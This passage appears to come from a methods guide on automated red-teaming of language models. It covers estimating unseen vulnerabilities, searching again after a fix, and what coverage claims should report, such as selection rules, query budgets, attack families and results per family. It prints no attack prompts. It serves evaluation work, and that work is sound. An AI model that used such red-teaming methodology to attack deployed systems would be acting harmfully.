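Estimates made before a fix do not carry over to the repaired model. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas say that each estimate applies only to the current version of the software. They also argue that Good–Turing automatically allows for bugs that cannot appear until developers fix another bug, since no more users can reach the hidden bugs than reach the one blocking them. But if the blocking bug is common, testers will have seen it many times, and it adds nothing to the number of bugs seen once. The estimate can then be close to zero even though the fix exposes many users to a new bug.

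An attack family that wins every generation can keep a search from finding weaker ones, so the red team should run new searches on the repaired model as well as replaying its saved attacks. After Samvelyan and colleagues retrained a model, a new search still found working attacks even though the saved ones almost always failed.

### What to report before claiming coverage

Kaur points out that a measured rate of harm depends not only on the model but also on the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and how the team samples prompts and replies, so the rate can change even when the model doesn't. This makes a single coverage figure hard to interpret. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, for example, defines coverage as the number of threat categories, out of six, in which the search succeeded, so six successes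 could be enough for full coverage. The study also reports how often successes recur in repeated trials and how many of a sample of successes experts rejected, which makes its other results easier to assess.

A red team that claims to have covered a model's weaknesses should state:

- the selection rule, including whether fitness affects the choice of parents, survivors or both, and any rule that protects variety;
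- the fraction of the population that survives each generation, and the population size;
- the budget in queries to the target, for each run and in total, with the number of replies sampled per prompt;
- the number of independent runs, and whether they shared seeds, a rewriting model or a judge;
- the overlap between runs, as the number of families that appeared in one run, in two runs and so on;
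- the families found, with the rule that grouped attacks into families and the results of any human checks on it;
- the results for each family, including attempts, confirmed successes and which behaviours it broke, before and after any fix.
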